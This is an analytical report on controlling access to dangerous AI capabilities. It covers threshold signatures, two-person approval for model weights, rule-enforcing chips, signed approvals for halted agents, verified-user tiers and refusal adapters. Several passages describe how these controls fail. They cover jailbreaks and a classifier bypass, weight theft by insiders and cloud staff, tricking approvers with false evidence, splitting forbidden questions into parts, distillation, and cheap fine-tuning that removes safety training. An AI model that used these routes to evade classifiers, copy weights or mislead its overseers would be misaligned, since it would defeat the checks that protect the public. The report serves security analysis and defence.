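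A threshold signature avoids this. Each holder uses a share to compute part of a signature, and the parts combine into one signature that anyone can check with a single public key. The example shows how this works. Directors 1 and 3 could recover the secret as 7 × 8 + 5 × 3 = 71, which is 5 modulo 11. The multipliers 7 and 5 depend only on which directors take part. Suppose that signing the message 4 meant multiplying it by the secret, which gives 20, or 9 modulo 11. Director 1 computes 4 × 7 × 8 = 224, which is 4 modulo 11, and director 3 computes 4 × 5 × 3 = 60, which is 5. These add up to 9, although neither director has worked out the secret.

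Multiplication would make a useless signature, because anyone could recover the key by dividing 9 by 4. In real schemes, the holders split a calculation that is infeasible to reverse. They can also create their shares jointly, so that the full key never exists.

This protects the key better than it protects a model, because the machine that runs the model still has to decrypt the weights.

A simpler approach is to give each official a separate signing key and count the valid signatures. This also shows who approved, which many threshold signatures do not.

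### Two people for access to the weights

Anthropic introduced a two-person rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These are for models that might significantly help people with a basic science education obtain or use weapons of mass destruction. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs access to the weights logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason, and gets a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic describes a rule that its access software enforces, and doesn't mention splitting a cryptographic key.

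The rule is one of more than 100 new controls. Another requires extra reviews for some changes to the code that protects the weights. An intruder who could change that code might not need to request access. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes, mainly in less sensitive files. The company also lists "reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as continuing work, so the controls had some exceptions in 2025.

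The research organisation RAND had recommended similar measures a year earlier. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and set out five security levels for companies that hold valuable weights.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of its controls |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access only for relevant teams; a log of who used the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Hardware security keys; records of every sensitive action |
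| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Two approvers for sensitive code; several for each full copy of the weights |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Occasional integrity tests for employees; hardware limits on output |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone |

At SL3, one of the people who approve a full copy of the weights must be a key executive, such as the head of information security. No more than 20 people should be able to make copies. RAND warns that two-person approval of code is worthless if somebody can skip it, for example with a "force submit" button or by editing the files directly. The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought a company must cut the number to the low tens to be secure, while others considered that unnecessary or impractical.

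An approved person who can read the weights can copy them, so RAND does not rely on approvals alone. It suggests letting researchers run any code on the weights but take away only about 1 gigabyte of output a month each, with at most 50 such accounts. At that rate, one researcher would need about 83 years to copy a 1-terabyte model, and 50 working together would need 20 months. RAND advises assuming that a thief could manage with a tenth of the file or less. Copying a tenth would take one researcher about eight years, or 50 researchers two months. RAND also suggests keeping total output below 1% of the weights a year, which is far less than 50 such accounts could take. A limit of this kind still works when the approvers are dishonest or mistaken, provided they can't change it.

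Few companies seem to have reached the higher levels. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. The companies don't publish their levels, so this was an informed guess.

Despite the similar names, ASL-3 requires less protection than SL3. Anthropic's policy covers "basic" insiders but excludes "sophisticated" ones, defined as those who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. These are the people who would use the two-person procedure. The procedure should still make it harder for one of them to steal the weights, but Anthropic did not promise to stop them. It instead emphasises that an outsider who takes over one employee's account is less likely to reach the weights. When Anthropic announced the measures, it said it would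 keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

### Staff of the cloud providers

A two-person rule covers only people who have to request approval. Anthropic's models run in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and in late 2025 there was a public dispute over whether Anthropic's commitments covered those companies' staff.

An outside critic pointed out that the ASL-3 standard promises strong protection against corporate espionage teams. The critic argued that a team backed by a senior executive at a cloud company could get physical access to machines running Claude and extract the weights, which would put Anthropic in breach of its own policy. The critic thought an attempt was unlikely, with about a 6% chance that any of the three cloud companies would consider one worthwhile in the following year. The critic's main concern was whether the policy meant what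 it appeared to mean.

A senior security official at Anthropic replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment, including its partners' clouds, without exception, but declined to discuss particular partnerships. Another Anthropic employee said that the threat was outside the policy's scope because Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders, a term that could include people at other companies with authorized access to the weights. The employee also doubted that a cloud company would try such a theft, and offered to push for clearer wording in the next version.

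The critic answered that "insiders" would normally mean Anthropic's own staff. On the broad reading, the exclusion might cover two or three thousand people instead of fifty or a hundred. The employee objected that people outside Anthropic would be a minority of the group, but could not explain why the definition referred to access to systems that process the weights instead of to the weights themselves. They did not reach agreement.

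The policy's wording supports the critic's reading of "insider". Its definition of a sophisticated insider appears in a footnote to the phrase "internal employees", and Anthropic's ASL-3 report covers partners' data centres separately. Anthropic requires these partners to have equivalent controls, including access approval, code review by several people and protection against insiders. A cloud engineer may therefore face a two-person rule too, but both people could work for the cloud company.

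It is disputed whether cloud staff could take the weights. A defender of the cloud companies pointed to Amazon's Nitro System, which gives Amazon's operators no way to read customers' data, and to an outside review that found no gaps in it. The critic replied that people with physical access to machines have a long record of defeating such protections. Researchers published inexpensive attacks on server memory in 2025 that support this point, but nobody has publicly shown that these attacks would work on the machines that run Claude.

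RAND's SL3 is stricter about outside companies. Cloud storage must use a network dedicated to sensitive data and machines not shared with other organisations, and no third-party service may access the weights.

### Chips whose rules several states set

Multi-party approval is harder to arrange between governments that distrust one another, because they have no common employer to choose the approvers. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a solution called FlexHEG. A manufacturer would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a small secure processor, and all data entering or leaving the chip would pass through that processor. Tampering with the case would permanently disable the chip and erase its secrets.

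The secure processor would enforce rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run or a requirement that weights leave the chip only in encrypted form. It would accept new rules only if k of n authorized parties signed them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that the signers could be certain important states or a large majority of participating states.

A chip's owner could try to avoid a new rule by never installing it. To prevent this, the processor would stop the chip unless it regularly received a signed update or renewal, perhaps every three months. But the signers could then impose harsher rules each time. Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest letting owners return permanently to a minimal set of rules, which might limit only how many chips can work together.

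The fallback guards against abusive signers by making some of their rules optional, including legitimate ones. For example, an owner who disliked a rule on encrypting weights could avoid it by accepting the minimal set.

The signers could also change who may sign and how many signatures an update needs. If nothing else restricted such changes, any k signers could remove the rest. Petrie and colleagues leave open how changing the signers would affect the system, and what happens after a faulty update or when a signing key is stolen or lost.

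The states would also have to trust the hardware that counts their signatures. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a design in which two rival blocs each supply a processor, and the device locks if their outputs differ. A hidden flaw in one bloc's processor would not be enough to break the rules. Both blocs would still have to trust the case and the part that compares the outputs.

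To catch tampering in the factory, Aarne and Petrie propose taking about one finished device in a thousand for detailed testing. If someone slipped in 1,000 altered devices, the chance of picking at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The chance of catching a single altered device would be only 0.1%. That is probably enough to discourage a secret project that needs thousands of chips, but it does little to stop the theft of a model, since one compromised device may be enough to extract a powerful model, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. Catching that device would depend on other safeguards, such as cameras and inspectors in the factories and random assignment of devices to customers.

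States that can make chips could also leave the agreement gradually by producing chips without the secure processor. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported that work had begun on a prototype costing less than $5,000 per unit but not meant to meet all the security requirements. They expected full development to take several years.

### Signed approvals for AI agents

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) applies multi-party approval to AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. The system halts an agent whose behaviour has drifted too far from its starting point. If the problem persists, the system may not restart the agent by itself, and a registered person must decide whether to resume, refuse or recalibrate.

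The decision takes the form of a signed record. The system supplies the evidence E, which includes a drift score, the cause of the halt and a fingerprint of the agent's recent actions. The person adds the decision D with a reason and signs both parts together. In the multi-party version, several people sign the same record separately, and it is valid if

number of different people i for whom V(pkᵢ, E ‖ D, σᵢ) = 1 is at least k

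Here pkᵢ is person i's public key, σᵢ is that person's signature, ‖ joins the two parts of the record, and V is 1 if the signature is genuine. Fernandez uses separate signatures instead of one threshold signature, so the record shows who approved.

Fernandez tested this with three registered signers and 7,000 generated events, and the program gave the expected result every time. In 2,000 of the events, someone with one valid key tried and failed to meet a threshold of two by forging another person's signature or counting the same signer twice. These results show that the program counts signatures correctly, but not how well the rule would work in an organisation, since no test included two dishonest signers or an honest signer who misunderstood the evidence.

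In another test, Fernandez submitted one genuine single-signer approval 1,000 times within its five-minute period of validity. A verifier that checked only the signature and the time accepted all 1,000 submissions. When the verifier also kept a list of approvals it had already accepted, it accepted only the first. Without such a list, a single approval may authorize the same action many times.

Fernandez calls the record "an accountability mechanism, not an access-control mechanism". A person with a valid key can sign a malicious decision, and the record will pass every check. The record ensures only that the signer can't later deny approving the decision and that the system didn't invent the approval. Requiring several signatures makes a malicious decision harder to approve, and Fernandez suggests adding limits on what each person may sign. Accountability might deter an employee who expects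 to stay with the company, but it would matter less to a spy who plans to leave the country with a copy of the weights.

### Collusion, absence and deception

Anthropic's rule controls access to a whole model, FlexHEG would control chips, and Fernandez's records control the restart of an agent. None of them locks a single capability inside a model. A threshold's value for such a lock would depend partly on who holds the key.

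A simple calculation shows what a threshold adds. Suppose that each key holder has a 5% chance of being corrupt or hacked and a 10% chance of being unavailable when someone needs approval, and that these chances are independent. The figures are only illustrative. The chance that at least k of n holders are corrupt or hacked is

P = Σ C(n, j) · 0.05ʲ · 0.95ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from k to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j holders out of n.

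| Signatures needed | Enough holders are corrupt or hacked | Too few holders are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 19% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring everyone to sign gives the best protection against misuse, but it often prevents legitimate use. That could matter in an epidemic, when a vaccine laboratory might need a locked capability quickly. A rule such as three out of five protects against misuse better than a single key holder does, and it prevents legitimate use less often.

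The figures depend heavily on the holders being independent of one another. If all five holders use the same signing software, and there is a 1% chance that an attacker has compromised it, the chance of misuse is at least 1% whatever the threshold. Holders who report to the same manager have a similar weakness. RAND describes cases in which an organisation's leaders agree to give an outsider access, sometimes secretly. Approvers who work for those leaders may feel unable to refuse. Choosing holders from different organisations would help, but would probably slow approval.

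Honest holders can also approve the wrong thing. RAND points out that a spy can pretend to be someone else and appeal to an employee's beliefs, for example that the company ought to be more open. A second approver offers some protection because the spy then has to convince two people, but may add very little if both see the same false justification on the same screen. In Fernandez's scheme, the signers judge evidence that the system itself has gathered. A compromised system couldn't forge their signatures, but it could get them to sign by showing them false evidence.

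Approval is also hard to take back. Anthropic's permissions expire, but expiry does not remove copies made while they were valid. If the holders combine their shares into a password or a permutation key, whoever receives it can reuse it without asking them. A threshold signature on a specific request avoids that problem, but people can still share the answer freely.

A threshold protects only the key, so dividing a model's password among five officials would not stop someone who can unlock the capability by fine-tuning the model instead.

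## Access for verified users on the developer's servers

Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their most dangerous cybersecurity capabilities with a simpler method than any described so far. The companies keep the weights on their own servers, customers send requests from an account, and the account's permissions determine what responses they can get. Unless somebody steals the weights, outsiders can't fine-tune the restriction away, delete it or search the model for clues to a key. They can still try to trick the system with a prompt, use someone else's account, or become approved customers and pass on what they get.

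The server can send different accounts to different models, apply different filters to accounts that share a model, or use a method such as GRAM to switch parts of a model on or off for each account.

### One model under two names

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 by giving an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a limited group of companies that defend computer systems or maintain critical software. The project started with about 50 partners, and in June Anthropic announced about 150 more in over 15 countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

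On 9 June, Anthropic released a successor as Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners and as Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Anthropic explained at the launch that both are the same underlying model, but Fable runs with a stricter set of classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. If these flag a request as related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or distillation, the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the service informs the user. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

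Switching models serves legitimate users better than refusing, since someone whose harmless question triggers a classifier still gets a decent answer. After the switch, even a clever prompt can't elicit a skill that Opus 4.8 doesn't have. The weak point is the classifier, because a request that gets past it reaches the full model.

Before the launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief first test. Another outside partner sent single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable complied with none. Anthropic reports that the classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks. Nobody tried to evade the classifiers in that test, so it measures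 how much they cover, not how well they resist attack.

Anthropic can lift the safeguards separately. At the launch, it planned a programme that would give biology researchers access to Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones still on. This follows the principle of least privilege more closely than a single "trusted" status would.

The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November. According to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), an entry in a software directory, organisations can apply for Mythos through a Cyber Verification Program or a Life Sciences Verification Program, and business customers can also use it through the Claude Security product. Companies that do general software work cannot get access. Customers need approval for Mythos's extra capability but pay the same price as for Fable.

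### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI's programme, which began as Trusted Access for Cyber, works mainly by having models refuse fewer requests from verified users. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates this with a request for code that exploits a published software flaw. The standard GPT-5.5 declined and offered defensive help. For a vetted defender, the same model wrote and tested the code but would not help run it against a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a separate model for a smaller group, helped with that too.

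OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5, the public model. GPT-5.5 therefore already had most of the dangerous skill, and only its refusals and classifiers kept the public from using it.

The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. The table shows what OpenAI offered at the end of November 2026. "Reduced" means the model refuses fewer security requests, though some safeguards remain.

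| Models | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general models | Standard refusals | Reduced | Reduced |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard refusals | Standard, with some exceptions | Reduced |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard refusals | Standard | Reduced |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced |
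| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced, with a separate approval |

A Blue member gets nothing extra from the newest general models. OpenAI apparently wants more evidence about a customer before it lets a stronger model refuse fewer of their requests.

GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November, has the tightest restrictions. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that only a small number of approved customers would have it at first, because of fears that it could supercharge cyberattacks. If it is more skilled than the public models, keeping it from other users withholds a capability, whereas GPT-5.5-Cyber mostly offered permission to use one.

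A company that applies has to pass a business identity check and then a review by OpenAI. Once the company is approved, an administrator still has to turn on access for particular staff or projects, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. People who sign in to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, through ChatGPT must also switch it on before making a request. Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely, so a harmless applicant may still be rejected.

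### Withdrawing access from everyone

Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 three days after launching it. On the afternoon of 12 June, the US government sent the company an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users.

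No developer could do this with an open-weight model. But the episode also shows that central control is crude when the account system lacks the relevant information about users. Anthropic could tell a Glasswing partner from a member of the public, but not a US citizen from a foreign citizen, so it responded to an order about some customers by cutting off all of them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concluded that AI developers and their customers now need to consider whether to check users' nationality.

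The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had gotten Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The company argued that new releases would more or less stop if regulators applied that standard to everyone. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

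Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this outcome, but the result still suggests that the bypass exposed little that an attacker couldn't already get elsewhere.

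Fortune (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that senior Anthropic staff negotiated with the Commerce Department and that US officials said they would lift the restrictions once the company had dealt with their security concerns. On 26 June, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, though Anthropic was still working with the government on access for the other Glasswing partners.

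By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic had already set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent, so that a small bypass would usually expose something harmless. The new classifier widened this safety margin by flagging more harmless requests during routine coding.

Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The scale would rate how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first criterion.

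Withdrawal only stops new answers. Any code that Fable had written before 12 June stayed with whoever had asked for it.

### Matching credentials to subjects

Anthropic and OpenAI approve customers for whole fields, such as cybersecurity. Wybitul proposes that experts instead divide a field into separate pieces of knowledge, rate the risk of each, and decide what a user must prove to get it. The paper includes an example from pathogen biology.

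| Risk | Example | What the user must show |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Basic knowledge | Nothing |
| Moderate | Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing method | Proof of identity |
| High | Viral surface proteins | A biosafety certificate |

As the model answers, the system classifies the answer and checks whether the user has the credential for that category. If not, the system refuses and names the missing credential. When the classification is uncertain, the system could instead allow the answer and keep a more detailed log.

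Wybitul estimates that an identity check costs less than $2 per user. The check is meant to deter misuse and leave a trail for investigators, but it doesn't show what the user intends. A biosafety certificate is better evidence because it shows that some authority already trusts the holder with dangerous material.

The design is meant to stop people from getting an answer to a forbidden question by breaking it into innocent-looking parts. Current systems refuse the whole question but answer the parts. Under Wybitul's scheme, the sensitive parts also require a credential, which users can't get by rewording a prompt. This works only if the dangerous knowledge divides into parts that most people don't need. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists the precursors of controlled chemicals as well as the chemicals themselves, which suggests that such a division is sometimes possible. Wybitul concedes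 that some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of things that harmless work also requires.

A developer could sort the answers with separate classifiers, as Anthropic does, but a classifier is usually weaker than the model it monitors, and attackers can exploit the difference. Wybitul therefore suggests using gradient routing to put each category of knowledge in its own module and checking credentials whenever a module becomes active. An attacker who kept the module inactive to avoid the check would also lose access to the knowledge, though nobody has tested this version.

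Wybitul's argument about convenience is strong for questions that models already refuse. If a developer asks for credentials only for those questions, legitimate users gain an option and lose nothing. But safety then depends on the vetting, because a dishonest person with a real certificate would get an answer that nobody got before.

The scheme adds work for users asking questions that models currently answer. Wybitul estimates that even if every question about pathogens required verification, this would affect only 0.85% of queries. Most users would never notice the check, but a microbiologist might face it every day, and one from a country that doesn't issue the certificate could fail it every time. The paper suggests manual approval for researchers from such countries. It also warns that linking people's real names to their questions creates a risk of surveillance and leaks.

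### Adapters that refuse

A developer could also change the model itself for each account. *LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) describes a system for selling a chatbot's features separately, so that one customer might pay for mathematics and another for coding. The base model can do everything, and each adapter makes it refuse one feature, whereas AdapterSwap used adapters to supply restricted knowledge. When a customer logs in, the server attaches an adapter for every feature the customer has not bought.

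To train an adapter, the team minimises

L = KL(P ‖ P₀) + average of [ −log P(c | x, δ) − log(1 − P(r | x, δ)) ]

Here P is the model with the adapter and P₀ is the model without it. The first term compares the two on ordinary conversation, to keep the adapter from changing how the model behaves there. In the second term, x is a question that needs the locked feature, c is a refusal and r is the proper answer. The symbol δ is a small disturbance to the model's internal activity, which the training program chooses to make an answer as likely as possible. The adapter has to learn to refuse despite this disturbance, which should help against jailbreaks that nobody has written yet.

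Attaching several such adapters at once caused a problem. Their effects added up, and the model replied "Sorry, sorry" to everything, including questions about features the customer had bought. Locket's merging rule prevents this by limiting the combined strength in each layer. If D₁, D₂ and so on are the changes that the attached adapters make to a layer's weights, the rule is

D = D₁ + D₂ + …

limit = τ × (strength of the strongest single adapter in that layer)

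if the strength of D exceeds the limit, multiply D by limit / strength of D

The strength of a change is the most it can amplify any input (its spectral norm). τ is a constant of at most 1. Suppose the strongest single adapter has strength 3, the sum has strength 4.8 and τ is 0.8. The limit is then 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, so the rule halves the sum. The team chose τ by trial, looking for a value at which the model still refused every locked feature but otherwise answered normally.

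He and colleagues tested four features on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters: mathematics, database queries, summarising, and general exam questions. The locked models refused every ordinary request for a locked feature, in every combination. Other features lost at most 7 percentage points, but this largest drop took the mathematics score from 28% to 21%, a loss of a quarter. It happened when the locked features included the exam questions, some of which are about mathematics. Virology and general biology also overlap, so locking a dangerous subject could well cause similar losses in related subjects.

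The team also attacked the locks with four established methods for generating jailbreaks. For comparison, they built password-locked models that refused requests without the password. The table gives the range across the four attacks on a DeepSeek mathematics model.

| Locked feature | Attacks that succeeded against a password lock | Attacks that succeeded against Locket |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 57–95% | 0–5% |
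| Database queries | 82–97% | 0–5% |
| Summarising | 25–88% | 0–4% |
| General exam questions | 12–89% | 2–4% |

Attacks also broke the password locks on the other models, but no attack on Locket succeeded more than 5% of the time. These results fill a gap in the evidence on passwords, since Liu and colleagues had not tested SudoLM against adversarial prompts. A password in the prompt evidently gives weak protection even on a hosted service, where fine-tuning isn't a threat.

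The numbers on both sides are weak because He and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no refusal phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". They did not check whether the reply was correct, so some of the successes may have been nonsense.

Each adapter is under 2% of the size of the model. Attaching one takes about a second at login and doesn't slow the answers. With eight features instead of four, the losses in refusal and in usefulness stayed within 15%.

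The Locket paper claims that every combination of features would need its own filter, just as it would need its own separately trained model. Anthropic lifts its cybersecurity and biology safeguards independently on a single model, which suggests otherwise. The better argument for Locket is that the refusal happens inside the model, so there is no weaker classifier to fool. However, the full capability stays in the base model, so anyone who stole the weights could use it by leaving the adapters off.

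### Shared accounts

Locket has no password that a customer could post online, and He and colleagues count this as protection against credential sharing. But they assume that the service can already identify its customers, and customers can share a login as easily as a password. The researchers didn't test login sharing. Unlike with a shared password, the developer can see a shared login in use and close it.

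OpenAI's rules and account controls address sharing more directly. Customers may not resell Daybreak access, pass other people's requests through it or build it into a product for outsiders. Since June 2026, individuals with access to its most permissive models have had to use a login method that resists phishing (tricking someone into giving up a password). Organisations with Red access must make staff sign in through the organisation's own login system. An API key works only for its own project. By default, GPT-6 Cyber also accepts requests only from approved network addresses, so a leaked key is of little use elsewhere.

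These controls work better against thieves than against customers who want to share their access. An approved employee can ask the model a friend's question from the right desk, with the right login, and nothing about the connection will look odd. To catch this, the developer would have to notice that the questions don't fit the customer's stated work. Restricted access has reportedly already failed in some way. VKTR ran a headline about an unauthorized group that accessed Anthropic's "most dangerous" AI days after its launch.

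### Learning from the answers

A customer can also use a model's answers to train another model. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it had found large-scale attempts to distil Claude to train competing models in authoritarian countries. It worries that such copies would spread nearly the same capabilities without the safeguards. The announcement does not give the number of accounts or requests.

Fable sends suspected distillation requests to Opus 4.8, so that the copier trains on a weaker model's answers. Anthropic gives no figures on how many attempts this catches or how many honest customers it affects. Distillation is harder to recognise than a question about hacking, because each request may be ordinary and only the pattern across thousands of them is suspicious. This is partly why Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including that of business customers.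 OpenAI lets some customers have their data deleted immediately, but generally requires them to set up a separate safety-processing arrangement before using GPT-6 Cyber with immediate deletion.

The number of answers a copier needs depends on the model being trained. One can be enough for a model that already has the skill, as with the password locks, but teaching a model something new takes far more. At Mythos 5.2's listed price of $40 per million output tokens, buying as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models would cost about $12,000. Training on model answers might work better or worse than training on the scientific papers used in that attack, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests price alone won't deter a company or a state. Requests for so much text on one subject are easy to notice, unless the buyer spreads them over many accounts.

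No key can close this route, because a key controls only whether the service produces an answer. The answer has to reach the user in readable form, and anyone who can read a text can copy it. Encryption protects the answer from eavesdroppers in transit, but the user receives it decrypted. A signature or a panel of approvers can establish that the request was legitimate, but neither controls what happens to the answer afterwards. Even if a program blocked copying on the user's screen, the user could photograph the text or write it down.

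A developer can limit how much each customer receives, watch for suspicious patterns, and make leaks traceable. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) notes that watermarks (hidden marks that tie a text to its source) cannot prevent misuse but make it less anonymous. Volume limits help against distillation, which needs many answers, but not against a single answer that is dangerous in itself, such as working code for breaking into a widely used program.

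### Hosted access and open weights

The features that make hosted access good at preventing misuse also have drawbacks for users. The developer can watch for misuse because it can read customers' questions. It can improve the safeguards overnight, so the model may refuse a request it accepted the day before. It can withdraw access from a criminal, but its government can also make it withdraw access from everyone abroad, as happened in June. A hospital or ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids these problems.

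Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that these burdens fall most heavily on poorer countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the graphics processors that AI needs. Most of the others can't train a leading model, so their main chance of having AI they control is to download a model and adapt it. Gomes expects that if developers and governments restrict open models without offering an alternative, people will turn to unofficial tools and to suppliers outside Western rules, where nobody monitors them.

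The evidence for that prediction is indirect. Gomes cites a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using public AI tools their employer had banned, but this is weak evidence of what happens when a developer withholds a model. The smuggling of at least $160 million worth of restricted NVIDIA chips is a closer parallel. It shows that some buyers will go to great lengths to get around a restriction, but not how many would give up.

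Gomes accepts the main opposing argument, that anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards, but replies that hosted models have the same weakness. In one experiment, researchers undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20. The result is a fair warning to companies that sell fine-tuning, but they can still refuse a job or stop offering the service. A developer can't stop people from fine-tuning weights they have already downloaded.

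Trusted-access programmes are close to what Gomes calls restriction with governed alternatives, which keeps more people where they can be overseen than a flat ban would. Gomes would prefer open weights on hardware that enforces rules, such as FlexHEG. That would suit users better, but it relies on chips that nobody makes yet, and physical attacks have defeated today's protected hardware.

The case for restricting a capability also weakens as open models improve. Kimi K2.7 could reproduce everything in the Amazon report, so blocking those tasks in Fable inconvenienced defenders and protected very little. But attackers can't download a capability that only Mythos has, so restricting it gives defenders time to find and repair flaws first, until someone publishes a model that is just as good.
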